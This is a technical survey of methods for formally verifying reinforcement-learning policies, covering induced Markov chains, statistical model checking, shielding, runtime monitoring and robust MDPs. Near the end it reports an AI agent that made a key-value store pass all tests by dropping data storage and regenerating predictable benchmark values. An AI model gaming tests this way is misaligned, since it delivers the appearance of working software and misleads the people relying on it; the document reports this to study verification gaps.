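Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. It builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network and read off the action.
3. Look up that action in the MDP and add its transitions, with their probabilities, to the chain.
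4. Do the same for every state that these transitions lead to, until no new states turn up.

Storm then evaluates the temporal formula on the finished chain. Each state has only one action, so there is nothing to maximise and the Bellman equations become linear. The method uses the network only as a function from states to actions, so it works for any architecture. A bigger network only makes each query slower.

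If the network outputs probabilities, step 3 covers every action with a positive probability. The chain then moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ σ(s)(a) × δ(s, a)(s′), with the sum over all actions a.

Suppose the robot's network has learned to go slow, but sensor noise makes it wrongly pick fast on 20 per cent of its visits to s0, independently each time. From s0 the chain moves

- to the goal with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58,
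- into a crash with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036,
- back to s0 with probability 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384.

The probability of success is 0.58 / (1 − 0.384) ≈ 0.942, so this network fails the requirement, while one that always goes slow passes with a probability of 0.9615. The network can go fast on about 10.7 per cent of its visits before its probability of success drops below 0.95.

The result also depends on the software around the network. A network may, for example, give its highest score to an action that is not available in the current state. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026). If the deployed system handles such cases differently, it follows a different policy, and the result may not hold for it.

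### Size of the chain

The chain can be far smaller than the MDP because it has only one action per state and leaves out states the policy never reaches. In one COOL-MC benchmark, a taxi must carry passengers without running out of fuel. The MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, but the chain for a trained network has only 252 states and 507 transitions. Under this network, the taxi completes two jobs with probability 1 and never runs out of fuel.

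The reduction is sometimes smaller. In another benchmark, an agent must avoid two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The chain still has a million states, one for every way of placing three objects on a hundred cells, but only 29 million transitions. COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build the chain, and Storm took four minutes to check it. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain has 89 million transitions, and the check failed.

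A randomised policy might not remove any states, because many networks give every action a positive probability. Every reachable state of the MDP is then also reachable in the chain.

When the MDP is small, Storm can compute the best policy directly, so there is little need to train a network. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) gives state explosion as a reason to train one for larger MDPs, where computing an optimal policy exactly becomes infeasible. Checking a fixed policy extends the range of models one can handle, but the obstacle benchmark suggests that the gain may be small.

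### What the method needs

Verifying a trained policy requires someone to supply a finite model with known probabilities. COOL-MC can train a network in one environment, such as a simulator, and verify it on a separately written MDP. It assumes no formal relation between the two, so errors in the MDP's transition probabilities carry over into the result.

The policy must be memoryless, or the states of the chain must include its memory. "Go slow once, then fast" becomes memoryless if each state also records the current mode, which splits s0 into two states. A recurrent neural network is harder to treat this way because its memory is a vector of real numbers that it updates at every step, so each new history may produce a new vector and hence a new state.

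Partial observation does not make a given memoryless policy harder to evaluate. In the sepsis study, the network receives only an observation of each state, but the chain still runs over the full states. Partial observation does make it undecidable in general whether some policy exceeds a threshold.

Sometimes the deployed machine's sensors are less precise than those used in training. If the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, one can allow every action the network would choose at any of the three. This gives a small MDP instead of a chain, and Gross and colleagues compute its minimum and maximum to get the worst and best case for the imprecise gauge.

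### The same policy under another requirement

Once the chain exists, one can check it against any number of further requirements. Volk and colleagues do this for the board game Orchard. They take the policy that Storm computed for winning and find that the players collect all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773. The best policy for that aim alone achieves 0.912.

A policy for winning has to spread the players' free choices from the basket over all the trees, while a policy for collecting cherries can use them all on the cherry tree. The value 0.773 is for the policy that Storm returned. Other policies may win just as often but take different fruit when two trees are equally full, and that can change the probability of collecting the cherries.

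One can also change the policy and build a second chain. The sepsis study removes one input of the network at a time and measures how much the probability of survival changes, which shows how much the policy relies on that input. (Replacing a policy in this way is a simple causal query, and some temporal logics can express it directly.)

### One decision, the closed loop, or all policies

"Verifying a policy" often means something other than checking an induced chain. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, by the strength of their guarantees, and by their temporal scope. By temporal scope, a *step-wise* method examines a single decision of the network, and a *multi-step* method examines how the network and its environment behave together over time.

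A step-wise problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and does not include the environment. The network violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. For example, X might contain all sensor readings within a small distance of the reading for "obstacle straight ahead", and Y might contain all outputs that rank "forward" highest.

An exact solver searches for a violating input and returns it if there is one. This search is NP-hard for common networks, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with network size. Faster methods compute bounds on the outputs for all of X at once. If no output within the bounds is unsafe, the property holds. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the method splits X into smaller regions and computes bounds for each.

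Some newer methods search for all the violating inputs instead of just one. Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds on the VCAS benchmark, while three approximate methods found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds.

For the robot whose network picks fast on 20 per cent of its visits, the different kinds of check give these results:

| What one checks | Question | Needs | Result |
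|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Does the network choose slow for every reading within the noise? | Network | No |
| Closed loop | How probable is success with this network? | Network and MDP | 0.942 |
| All policies | How low and how high can the probability of success be? | MDP | 0.9 to 0.9615 |

The step-wise answer would also be "no" if the network picked fast on only 5 per cent of its visits, even though its probability of success would then be 0.956, which meets the requirement. Conversely, a network that always chooses slow passes the step-wise check on any floor, even the slippery one, where its probability of success is 0.926. A step-wise check is enough only if one already knows which decisions are unsafe and that avoiding them meets the requirement.

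An experiment by Gross shows that a policy can make nearly all decisions correctly and still violate a requirement. Gross had two large language models write the weights of small policy networks from a description of the task, without any training. The model checker COOL-MC checked each network, and if it failed, the language model received the result and edited the weights. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network achieved the optimal probability. A further test required the agent to keep a fuel reserve on its way. In one run, the language model edited the network to agree with a list of optimal actions. This raised its accuracy to 98.4 per cent, but the network no longer met the fuel requirement. The language model repaired it after one round of feedback from COOL-MC.

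### Temporal properties and scale

Step-wise methods are the most mature and make up nearly all the entries in the survey's table of methods. Only three entries are multi-step. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for multi-step verification, because reasoning about whole paths quickly enlarges the state space. They also note that it has no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare methods or measure progress.

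For properties written in LTL, the product of the model with an automaton can be exponentially larger than the model itself. This growth comes from the length of the formula, so it matters little for short requirements like the robot's errand with two crossings.

The survey lists policies with memory among the main open problems. Existing methods for recurrent networks either replace the network's memory with a finite number of modes or follow it for a fixed number of steps. Both can include memory contents that no real history produces, and so report violations that could never happen. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, raise a similar problem because their decisions can depend on a history of varying length. The survey also lists environments that differ from their models and rare failures over long periods.

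### Quantum circuits and language models as policies

COOL-MC only needs to query the policy, so the policy doesn't have to be an ordinary neural network. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applies the method to policies that run as quantum circuits. Measuring the circuit gives a random action, and hardware noise changes the action probabilities. Gross simulates the circuit on a classical computer, calculates these probabilities in each state, and builds the chain from them.

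The largest model is a version of the game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The quantum policy and a classical network with similar training produce chains of the same size, 496 states and 2,080 transitions, because both give every action a positive probability. The chicken gets across with probability 0.621 under the quantum policy and 0.7 under the classical one. Checking took 84 seconds for the quantum policy and 4 for the classical one, and the circuit simulation accounts for most of the difference.

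Gross then added noise to every gate of the circuit. Bit-flip and depolarising noise made the policies worse in all three environments. A small amount of amplitude damping improved the quantum policy in a seven-state skiing task enough to beat the classical one by 27 per cent. That may not mean much, since without noise both policies reached the goal less than half the time. On the benchmark Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice, the two policies reached the goal with probabilities of only 0.03 and 0.04, whereas the network in the 2022 COOL-MC study fell into the water with a probability of 0.18. Gross says he did not aim for strong policies. The results are exact for the simulated noise, but the noise on real hardware may be different.

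In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use a language model as the policy. One program turns each state into a prompt, and a second extracts the action from the language model's answer. On Frozen Lake, the prompt describes the 4 × 4 grid, the holes, the chance of slipping and the current position, and the model has to answer with one of four moves. The language models generally did worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning. They were small open models that run on a local machine, such as Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

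The result applies to the language model together with its prompt, the program that reads its answers, and the random seed. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Language models normally choose their words at random. Checking such a policy exactly would require the probability of each action, which their software did not provide. The language model receives only the current state. If it also received the conversation so far, each history would be a separate state of the chain.

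### Estimating the probability from simulated runs

If the chain is too large to build, one can simulate the policy many times and count how often it succeeds. Statistical model checking does this with a stated error and confidence. Each run counts as 1 if it meets the specification and 0 otherwise, and the estimate p̂ is the average over n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more from the true probability p:

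Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable chance of error δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 per cent (δ = 0.05) require about 18,400 runs. This number does not depend on the size of the model. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that simulation needs only constant memory and can handle models with billions of states.

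Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the number of runs only from 18,400 to about 26,500, whereas halving the error quadruples it. The robot that picks fast on 20 per cent of its visits has a true value of 0.942, which is less than 0.01 below the threshold, so 18,400 runs will usually be too few to show whether it passes. Reducing the error to 0.004 would settle the question, but that takes about 115,000 runs.

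Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a policy crashes once in a million runs, 18,400 runs will probably contain no crash. Sharper bounds than Hoeffding's exist for this case, but 18,400 runs without a crash are too few for any of them to rule out a crash probability of one in ten thousand with 95 per cent confidence.

Simulation can also do without a model if one can run the real system. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, evaluate policies from recorded runs alone, as a regulator without access to the software might. They recorded 100 runs of a racing game, measured by how much each run kept or broke rules such as a speed limit, and used these scores to decide how to retrain the policy. By the formula above, 100 runs give a probability only to within about 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence, and Sakano and colleagues say their method does not address coverage or rare events.

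*Falsification* searches for a single run that breaks the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification. It finds bugs effectively, but one bad run does not show that a policy violates a probabilistic requirement. The always-slow robot, for example, meets its requirement but crashes in one run out of 26 on average.

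### Sampling policies

Simulation does not directly give the maximum or minimum over all policies, because a simulator needs a policy to choose the actions. D'Argenio and colleagues note that many tools select each action with equal probability without alerting the user. For the robot, this means tossing a fair coin in s0, which would give a result of about 0.921. This is neither the maximum nor the minimum, and nobody intends to use the policy that produces it.

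*Lightweight strategy sampling* simulates many policies without storing any of them as a table. It represents each policy as a number, such as a 32-bit integer. In a state with k actions, the tool hashes that number together with the state and takes the result modulo k to select the action. The same number always selects the same action in the same state, so it defines a memoryless deterministic policy. The tool draws many numbers at random and estimates the value of each policy from simulated runs.

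A sampled policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.95 shows that the maximum is at least 0.95. Sampling cannot show in finite time that the maximum is at most 0.95, because it may always have missed a better policy. For the robot, half of all numbers give the always-slow policy, so the tool finds it at once. But if the best result depends on choosing correctly between two actions in each of 30 states, only about one random policy in a billion makes all 30 choices correctly. Orchard has more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ memoryless deterministic policies, but 32 bits can represent only about four billion of them.

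The confidence level also needs a correction. Among a thousand estimates, each with 95 per cent confidence, about fifty could be off by more than the stated error, and the highest estimate may well be one of them. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of policies. For a thousand policies and an error of 0.01, each policy then needs about 53,000 runs instead of 18,400.

### Shielding

A *shield* uses the same probabilities while the agent is running, to block actions that are too dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. A model checker computes these risks in advance:

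risk(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a)(s′) × (minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′).

A *pre-shield* offers the agent only actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if its risk is too high. If every action in a state has a risk above the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

The robot's risk is 0.0385 if it goes slow and 0.1 if it goes fast, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks fast. With the shield, the network that picked fast on 20 per cent of its visits always goes slow, and its probability of success rises from 0.942 to 0.9615. The shield works for any network and can also protect the agent during training.

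Like the other exact methods, shielding needs a model of the environment, but the model only has to include what matters for safety. The system must also be able to identify its current state in the model. Marzari and colleagues note that most demonstrations so far involve small, discrete environments.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. Suppose the robot can also wait in s0, and the threshold is 0.03. Since the robot could wait forever after a slow attempt, the risk of going slow is now only 0.02, and the shield allows it every time. A robot that keeps going slow still crashes with probability 0.0385. The shield would also allow a robot to wait forever, which is safe but never reaches the goal.

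## Which safety questions a fixed configuration cannot answer

Suppose a check has shown that the always-slow robot succeeds with probability 0.9615, and its owner then installs a faster controller. The old result does not establish whether the robot still meets its requirement of 0.95. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) describes this as a general limitation of temporal logics, which evaluate a formula on a fixed configuration of the system. Its two examples of questions that such a logic cannot express are whether a system will remain safe after a switch to a high-performance controller, and how likely failure would have been under a different policy in the past.

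One can write the argument out like this:

1. A check evaluates a formula for one policy and one set of dynamics.
2. After the check, the policy or the dynamics change.
3. A change can move the probability of the formula from above the threshold to below it.
4. So the check does not settle whether the system is safe after the change.

Premise 2 describes normal use, since engineers retrain networks and floors wear down. The robot is an example of premise 3, because its probability of success drops from 0.9615 to 0.9 if it always goes fast, and to 0.926 if it goes slow on the slippery floor. The conclusion is fairly modest, since it is compatible with the changed robot being as safe as before, or safer.

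Premise 1 is the doubtful one. It fits the standard account in *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), where a check takes one MDP, one policy and one LTL formula and computes one probability. But model checkers and some logics can do more than that. Kazemi and Paoletti themselves note that logics for probabilistic hyperproperties, which relate the probabilities of several events to one another, can already compare two policies. However, these logics cannot express the question about the past.

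### Checks that cover every policy

A check of an MDP can cover every policy at once, as a PCTL check does. The robot's minimum over all policies is 0.9, so a requirement of at least 0.9 would hold whatever controller the owner installed. It would hold even if the owner replaced the controller mid-run, because "slow for three attempts, then fast" is also a history-dependent policy.

The actual threshold of 0.95 lies between the minimum and the maximum, so the owner has to check the new controller separately. That check may not cover a mid-run switch, because the induced chain leaves out states that the policy never reaches from the initial state. For the trained taxi network, the chain contained only 252 of the MDP's 8,576 states. If this network takes over in a state outside those 252, its certificate does not apply, and the taxi could run out of fuel even though both networks passed their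 own checks. To rule this out, the owner would have to check the new network from every state in which it might take over.

Quantifying over policies also leaves the dynamics fixed, and the dynamics can matter more than the policy. In the Orchard game, the best policy wins with probability 0.6314 if the die is fair. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The best winning probability is then 0.4315 when the die's probabilities are as unfavourable as possible and 0.7961 when they are as favourable as possible. They remark that this small change to the die has a much larger influence than the players' strategy.

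### Running the checker again

When there are only a few known changes, it is right to run the model checker again on each changed model. The owner of the robot can check the new controller before installing it, and can check the old controller with a model of a second floor before moving the robot there.

Verification gets harder when a system can change in many ways. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) studies sets of MDPs that describe variations of one system, such as a room with a chair in different places. One of its benchmarks contains 94 million MDPs. Checking them one by one covered 3.7 per cent in 24 hours, and at that rate the whole set would take about 27 days.

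If a probability can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many models. Suppose a slow attempt may crash with any probability c between 0.02 and 0.04, and still reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Checks at 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 do not by themselves cover the values in between. For the robot, a formula does:

probability of success under always slow = 0.5 / (0.5 + c).

This falls as c rises, so the worst case is at c = 0.04, and the robot fails once c exceeds about 0.026. In a larger model, the worst case need not lie at an end of the range, and the formula can become enormous. Volk and colleagues report that it is very large even for a simplified Orchard with 90 states. Storm can also verify a whole region of parameter values without computing the formula, but this is no longer an ordinary check of one model.

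*Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) describes a method by Filieri and colleagues that prepares such formulas before deployment. At runtime, the system inserts the values it has measured instead of running the model checker again, so repeated checks take little computation. But the system still has to measure the new values, and until it does, the robot may be running below its required probability.

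Repeated checks cannot answer questions about a run that has already happened. Suppose the robot went fast and crashed, and an investigator asks whether it would have arrived had it gone slow. A check of the always-slow policy gives a probability of 0.9615, but that applies to a new run. The crash is evidence about the chance events in the run that happened. If there was oil on the floor, for example, a slow attempt might have crashed too. Simulating more runs doesn't help, because each run draws new chance events.

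The MDP gives the probability of a crash at each speed, but not how often the same circumstances would cause a crash at both. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, point out that many causal models can be compatible with the same MDP and give different answers to such counterfactual questions. They add that the transition probabilities often come from limited data. In their example, the estimated model implies that a different dose would have prevented a sepsis patient's bad outcome, while other models that fit the data imply that it would have happened anyway.

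### Putting the change into the model

One can build a larger model that includes the possible changes instead of checking many models. For example, the state of the robot could also record whether the floor is dry or slippery. If the modeller knows how likely each condition is, the larger model is an ordinary MDP and can be checked as one.

The result is then an average. Suppose one building in ten has the slippery floor. Over all buildings, always slow succeeds with probability

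0.9 × 0.9615 + 0.1 × 0.9259 ≈ 0.958,

which meets the requirement. In the slippery building, though, every run succeeds with probability only 0.926. By this average, the robot would pass even if almost a third of all buildings had the slippery floor. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, distinguish between the two ways of counting. Under the *prior* semantics, chance picks the environment once, before the run, and the value of a policy is its average over the environments. Under the *universal* semantics, an adversary picks the environment, and the value is the one in the worst environment. The manufacturer may be content with the average, but the people in the slippery building probably aren't.

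Asking for the best policy raises a further problem, because that policy may use the variable that records the environment. This is fine if the agent can observe that variable. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a delivery robot that scans each room for chairs when it enters and then plans its path, so its policy may depend on where the chairs are.

Often the agent cannot observe the environment. Bordais and Raskin illustrate this with a card game in which a deck has three cards of two types, and the player has to guess which type appears twice. The player may first ask for random draws from the full deck. If the composition of the deck is part of the state, the best policy guesses correctly with probability 1 without drawing a card. A player who cannot see the composition and draws once does best by naming the type drawn, which is right with probability 2/3. Three draws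 raise this to 20/27, about 0.74. More draws bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but it never reaches 1.

The same problem can arise in medicine. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) imagine two populations of patients who respond differently to a treatment and whom doctors cannot tell apart. A larger MDP with the population in its state would allow a different therapy for each, but the doctors need one therapy that works for both, though it may adapt to the patient's response. Finding it requires a model that hides the population from the policy.

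The larger model gives the correct value for a fixed policy that doesn't use the hidden information, such as the always-slow robot's policy of going slow on every floor. As with poor sensors, the minimum over all policies is also safe to use, and only a good maximum can be misleading.

One may also have no probabilities for the environments at all. The modeller can then treat the environment as a further choice, like the choice of action. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the resulting model a *quotient MDP*. In each state it offers every action in every version that occurs in some member of the family. If the slippery floor affects only slow attempts, the robot's quotient MDP has three actions in s0: fast, slow on the dry floor, and slow on the slippery floor. Its minimum is 0.9 and its maximum 0.9615. This gives a different kind of answer depending on the threshold:

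- At 0.9, every policy passes on both floors, because the minimum meets the threshold.
- At 0.97, no policy passes on either floor, because the maximum is too low.
- At 0.95, the result is inconclusive. The maximum meets the threshold only because the policy may choose the dry floor as well as the speed. On the slippery floor, no policy does better than 0.926.

The quotient MDP also allows the floor to change between attempts, so its minimum can be too pessimistic for an environment that is unknown but never changes. Raskin and Sankur similarly criticize models whose dynamics vary independently at each step, because a policy in such a model cannot benefit from what it learned about the environment earlier in the run.

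A larger model works well if the modeller can list the possible changes, the policy may see whatever the state records, and the probabilities of the changes are known or the minimum is high enough. It doesn't help with a change that nobody thought of, and it makes the state explosion worse.

### Question forms and their quantifiers

Let V(σ, δ) be the probability that the specification holds under policy σ and dynamics δ. Most of the questions so far are about V, and they differ in which of its two arguments they fix. In the table, an ordinary check means fixing the dynamics and computing either V for one policy or the minimum or maximum of V over all policies.

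| Form | Question about the robot | Does an ordinary check answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| This policy, these dynamics: V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 | Does the always-slow robot meet the requirement on the floor in the model? | Yes. Its value is 0.9615, so it passes. |
| Some policy: ∃σ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 | Is there any controller that meets it on this floor? | Yes. The maximum is 0.9615, so there is one. |
| Every policy: ∀σ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 | Can the owner install any controller at all? | Yes. The minimum is 0.9, so the owner cannot. |
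| Every dynamics: ∀δ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 | Does the always-slow robot meet it on every floor it may have to cross? | Only for a short list of floors, with one check for each. |
| One policy for all dynamics: ∃σ ∀δ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 | Is there one controller that meets it on every floor, without being told which floor it is on? | Not in general. |
| A policy for each: ∀δ ∃σ V(σ, δ) ≥ 0.95 | Is there a suitable controller for every floor, if the owner may choose it after seeing the floor? | Only for a short list of floors, with one check for each. |
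| Comparison: V(σ₁, δ) ≥ V(σ₂, δ) | Is the new controller at least as safe as the old one? | With two checks, if both controllers are known. |
| Counterfactual | The robot went fast and crashed. Would it have arrived if it had gone slow? | No. |

The order of the quantifiers determines whether the policy σ may depend on the floor δ. ∃σ ∀δ requires a single policy for all floors, while ∀δ ∃σ allows a different policy for each floor.

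Comparing two policies requires checking each one and subtracting the results. No single PCTL formula can express the comparison, because each P operator in PCTL ranges over all policies independently and cannot refer to a particular one. Two checks are not enough for a question about all pairs of policies, such as whether a controller that arrives sooner always crashes more often.

Every entry except the counterfactual is a statement about V. The counterfactual concerns a single run, while V is a probability over all runs, so knowing V for every policy and all possible dynamics would not answer it. Kazemi and Paoletti's claim holds without qualification for this kind of question. For the others, whether it holds depends on how much is allowed to vary, and much of the later work on uncertain models develops ways to let more vary without checking every case.

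### Wrong models, changed worlds and wrong specifications

Even a certificate for exactly the right question can fail to protect people, although the algorithm made no mistake and the model meets the formula. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for software that AI agents write. It calls the difference between the model and the real environment the *model gap*, and the difference between the written requirements and what people actually want the *requirement gap*. A formal proof closes neither gap, because it relates only the program, the written requirements and the model to one another. The same is true of a check on an MDP, though it helps to distinguish a model that was wrong from the start from one that became wrong later.

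A model can be wrong from the start because its probabilities come from too few tests. Suppose engineers see two crashes in 100 slow attempts and enter 0.02 as the crash probability. If the true probability is 0.04, they had a 23 per cent chance of seeing two crashes or fewer. In that case, the certificate for 0.9615 never held for the real robot. A model can also leave out something relevant. Krentsel and colleagues mention proofs that a program survives a crash without losing data, which may rest on a wrong assumption about how the storage device writes data.

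A model can be accurate on the day of the check and become wrong later because the world changes. For example, someone polishes the floor, and slow attempts crash more often. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a graphics-processor program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it less memory. Better tests before deployment would not have found these problems, because the changes had not happened yet. Installing a new controller also means the certificate no longer applies, but the owner knows about that change.

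Henzinger and colleagues propose to watch for both problems while the system runs. Their monitor uses the model to predict the next state, scores the prediction against what happens, and averages the scores. It reports an interval that contains the true average score with high probability. The score can be the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. For a slow attempt, the robot's model gives the three possible next states probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.48. The average score is about 0.519 if the model is right and 0.538 on the slippery floor.

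Because the difference is small, the interval excludes 0.519 at 95 per cent confidence only after roughly 3,700 slow attempts on the slippery floor, according to the formula that Henzinger and colleagues give for its width. By then the robot has crashed about 150 times. Larger errors show up sooner, and on benchmark models a few hundred observations were often enough to tell which of two models predicts better. The monitor takes only about 260 microseconds per step even with a million possible next states, so computing time is not the obstacle. The score is an average over the whole history, so a late change takes longer to show than an error present from the start.

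A specification can be wrong even when the model is perfect. Suppose the label "crash" means that the robot's bumper sensor fires. A robot that rolls over a cable and pulls a lamp off a table still satisfies ¬crash U goal if it reaches the goal without the sensor firing. The monitor would not detect this error, because every prediction about the labelled states is correct. Krentsel and colleagues list omission, ambiguity, conflict and change as sources of such errors. The requirement to stop for obstacles "with 99 per cent probability" is ambiguous, because it had one reading in LTL and another in PCTL.

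Several of these errors can occur together. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them when asked. The test workload misrepresented real use, and the requirements did not include keeping whatever values users supply. A more realistic workload would have exposed this trick but would not have added the missing requirement.

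More data, or ranges instead of exact probabilities, can help with a wrong model. Monitoring and new checks help when the world changes, and so do ranges if the change stays within them. None of these remedies helps with a wrong specification, which someone has to notice by comparing what the robot does with what people wanted it to do.

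## Uncertain transition probabilities

The result of 0.9615 for the always-slow robot assumes that a slow attempt crashes with probability exactly 0.02. If it is an unknown number p instead, and a slow attempt still reaches the goal with probability 0.5, the probability of success x is 0.5 / (0.5 + p), which simplifies to

x = 1 / (1 + 2p).

This falls below the required 0.95 once p exceeds 1/38, or about 0.0263, which is not far above the nominal 0.02.

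Suppose the engineers estimated p at 0.02 from 1,000 slow attempts, 20 of which ended in a crash. The 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.012 to 0.031, and at the upper end the robot succeeds with probability 0.942. The robot may well be safe enough, because most of the interval lies below 0.0263, but the data do not support a certificate for 0.95. Sixty crashes in 3,000 attempts would support one, because the upper end of the interval would be about 0.0257.

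### Interval and robust MDPs

A *robust MDP* has a set of possible transition functions, its *uncertainty set*, in place of a single one. Each member of the set gives an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. The task, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it, is to find a policy that does as well as possible under the worst member of the set. With V(σ, δ) again standing for the probability of the specification under policy σ and dynamics δ, the *robust value* is

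max over policies σ of min over δ in the uncertainty set of V(σ, δ).

Ou and Bi (2024) trace the idea to the 1970s in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Two independent papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave it its modern form.

An *interval MDP* is a robust MDP that gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. Its uncertainty set contains every choice of probabilities within these bounds that adds up to 1 for each state and action. If the 1,000 slow attempts ended 500 times at the goal, 20 times in a crash and 480 times still in s0, separate 95 per cent intervals for the three outcomes are roughly

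- goal: 0.469 to 0.531,
- crash: 0.012 to 0.031,
- s0: 0.449 to 0.511.

The probabilities for going fast stay at 0.9 and 0.1, as if the engineers knew them exactly.

Another common choice is to limit the error of the whole distribution instead of each probability. An *L1-MDP* allows every distribution whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most some number d. With d = 0.04, the worst case for the robot moves 0.02 of probability from the goal to the crash, and always choosing slow succeeds with probability 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.923.

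Intervals can also absorb a deliberate simplification. If a modeller merges several states whose probabilities differ slightly, an interval can cover all of them. Suilen and colleagues note that control engineers use this to turn a system with continuous positions and speeds into a finite model whose temporal guarantees carry over to the original. (Intervals also appear in bounds on counterfactual probabilities.)

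### The robust Bellman equation

For interval MDPs, the Bellman equation needs only one addition. The value of an action is now its average under the worst distribution that the uncertainty set allows:

x(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × x(s′).

Here U(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions for action a in state s. One can read the equation as a game in which the agent picks an action, then an opponent, called *nature* in the literature, picks the distribution.

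Robust value iteration substitutes the current numbers into the right-hand side, just as ordinary value iteration does, but it has to solve the inner minimisation for every state and action in every round. For intervals, a greedy procedure does this:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each of them its lower bound. The probability still missing from 1 is the budget.
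3. Go through the sorted list and raise each state to its upper bound until the budget runs out.

Suppose the current values are 0 for the crash, 0.9 for s0 and 1 for the goal, and the robot considers going slow. The lower bounds add up to 0.012 + 0.449 + 0.469 = 0.930, so the budget is 0.070. Raising the crash to 0.031 uses 0.019 of it. Raising s0 to its upper bound would take 0.062, but only 0.051 is left, so s0 ends up at 0.500. The goal keeps its lower bound of 0.469. The worst-case value of going slow is therefore

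0.031 × 0 + 0.500 × 0.9 + 0.469 × 1 = 0.919.

This is more than the 0.9 for going fast, so 0.919 becomes the new value of s0. The next round gives 0.9285, and the values converge to 0.469 / 0.5 = 0.938. Always slow is still the best policy, but it guarantees a success probability of only 0.938. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the best case, in which always slow succeeds with probability 0.978.

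Uncertainty can also change which policy is best. Suppose the goal probability is again exactly 0.5, but the engineers have run so few tests that p could be as high as 0.06. The always-slow policy then guarantees a probability of only 1 / 1.12 ≈ 0.893, so a robot designed for the worst case should go fast, even though going slow looks better with the nominal probabilities.

Policy iteration carries over in the same way, but linear programming carries over only in part. In a robust MDP, the value of a state must be at least the *worst-case* value of each action, which means it must be at least the action's average value under at least one allowed distribution. Requiring only one of several inequalities to hold generally gives a constraint that is not convex, and standard solvers cannot handle it efficiently.

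Suilen and colleagues report that researchers tend to prefer policy iteration for robust MDPs, although value iteration usually performs better on ordinary ones. The argument is that policy iteration solves fewer inner minimisations, but Suilen and colleagues know of no extensive experiment that confirms this. PRISM and Storm both support interval MDPs, but few tools support other uncertainty sets.

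### Rectangularity

In the robust Bellman equation, nature minimises separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set allows every combination of the separate choices. Such a set is called *(s, a)-rectangular* and is the product of one set U(s, a) for each state and action. Interval MDPs have this property by definition. In an *s-rectangular* set, the choices for different states are independent, but those for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

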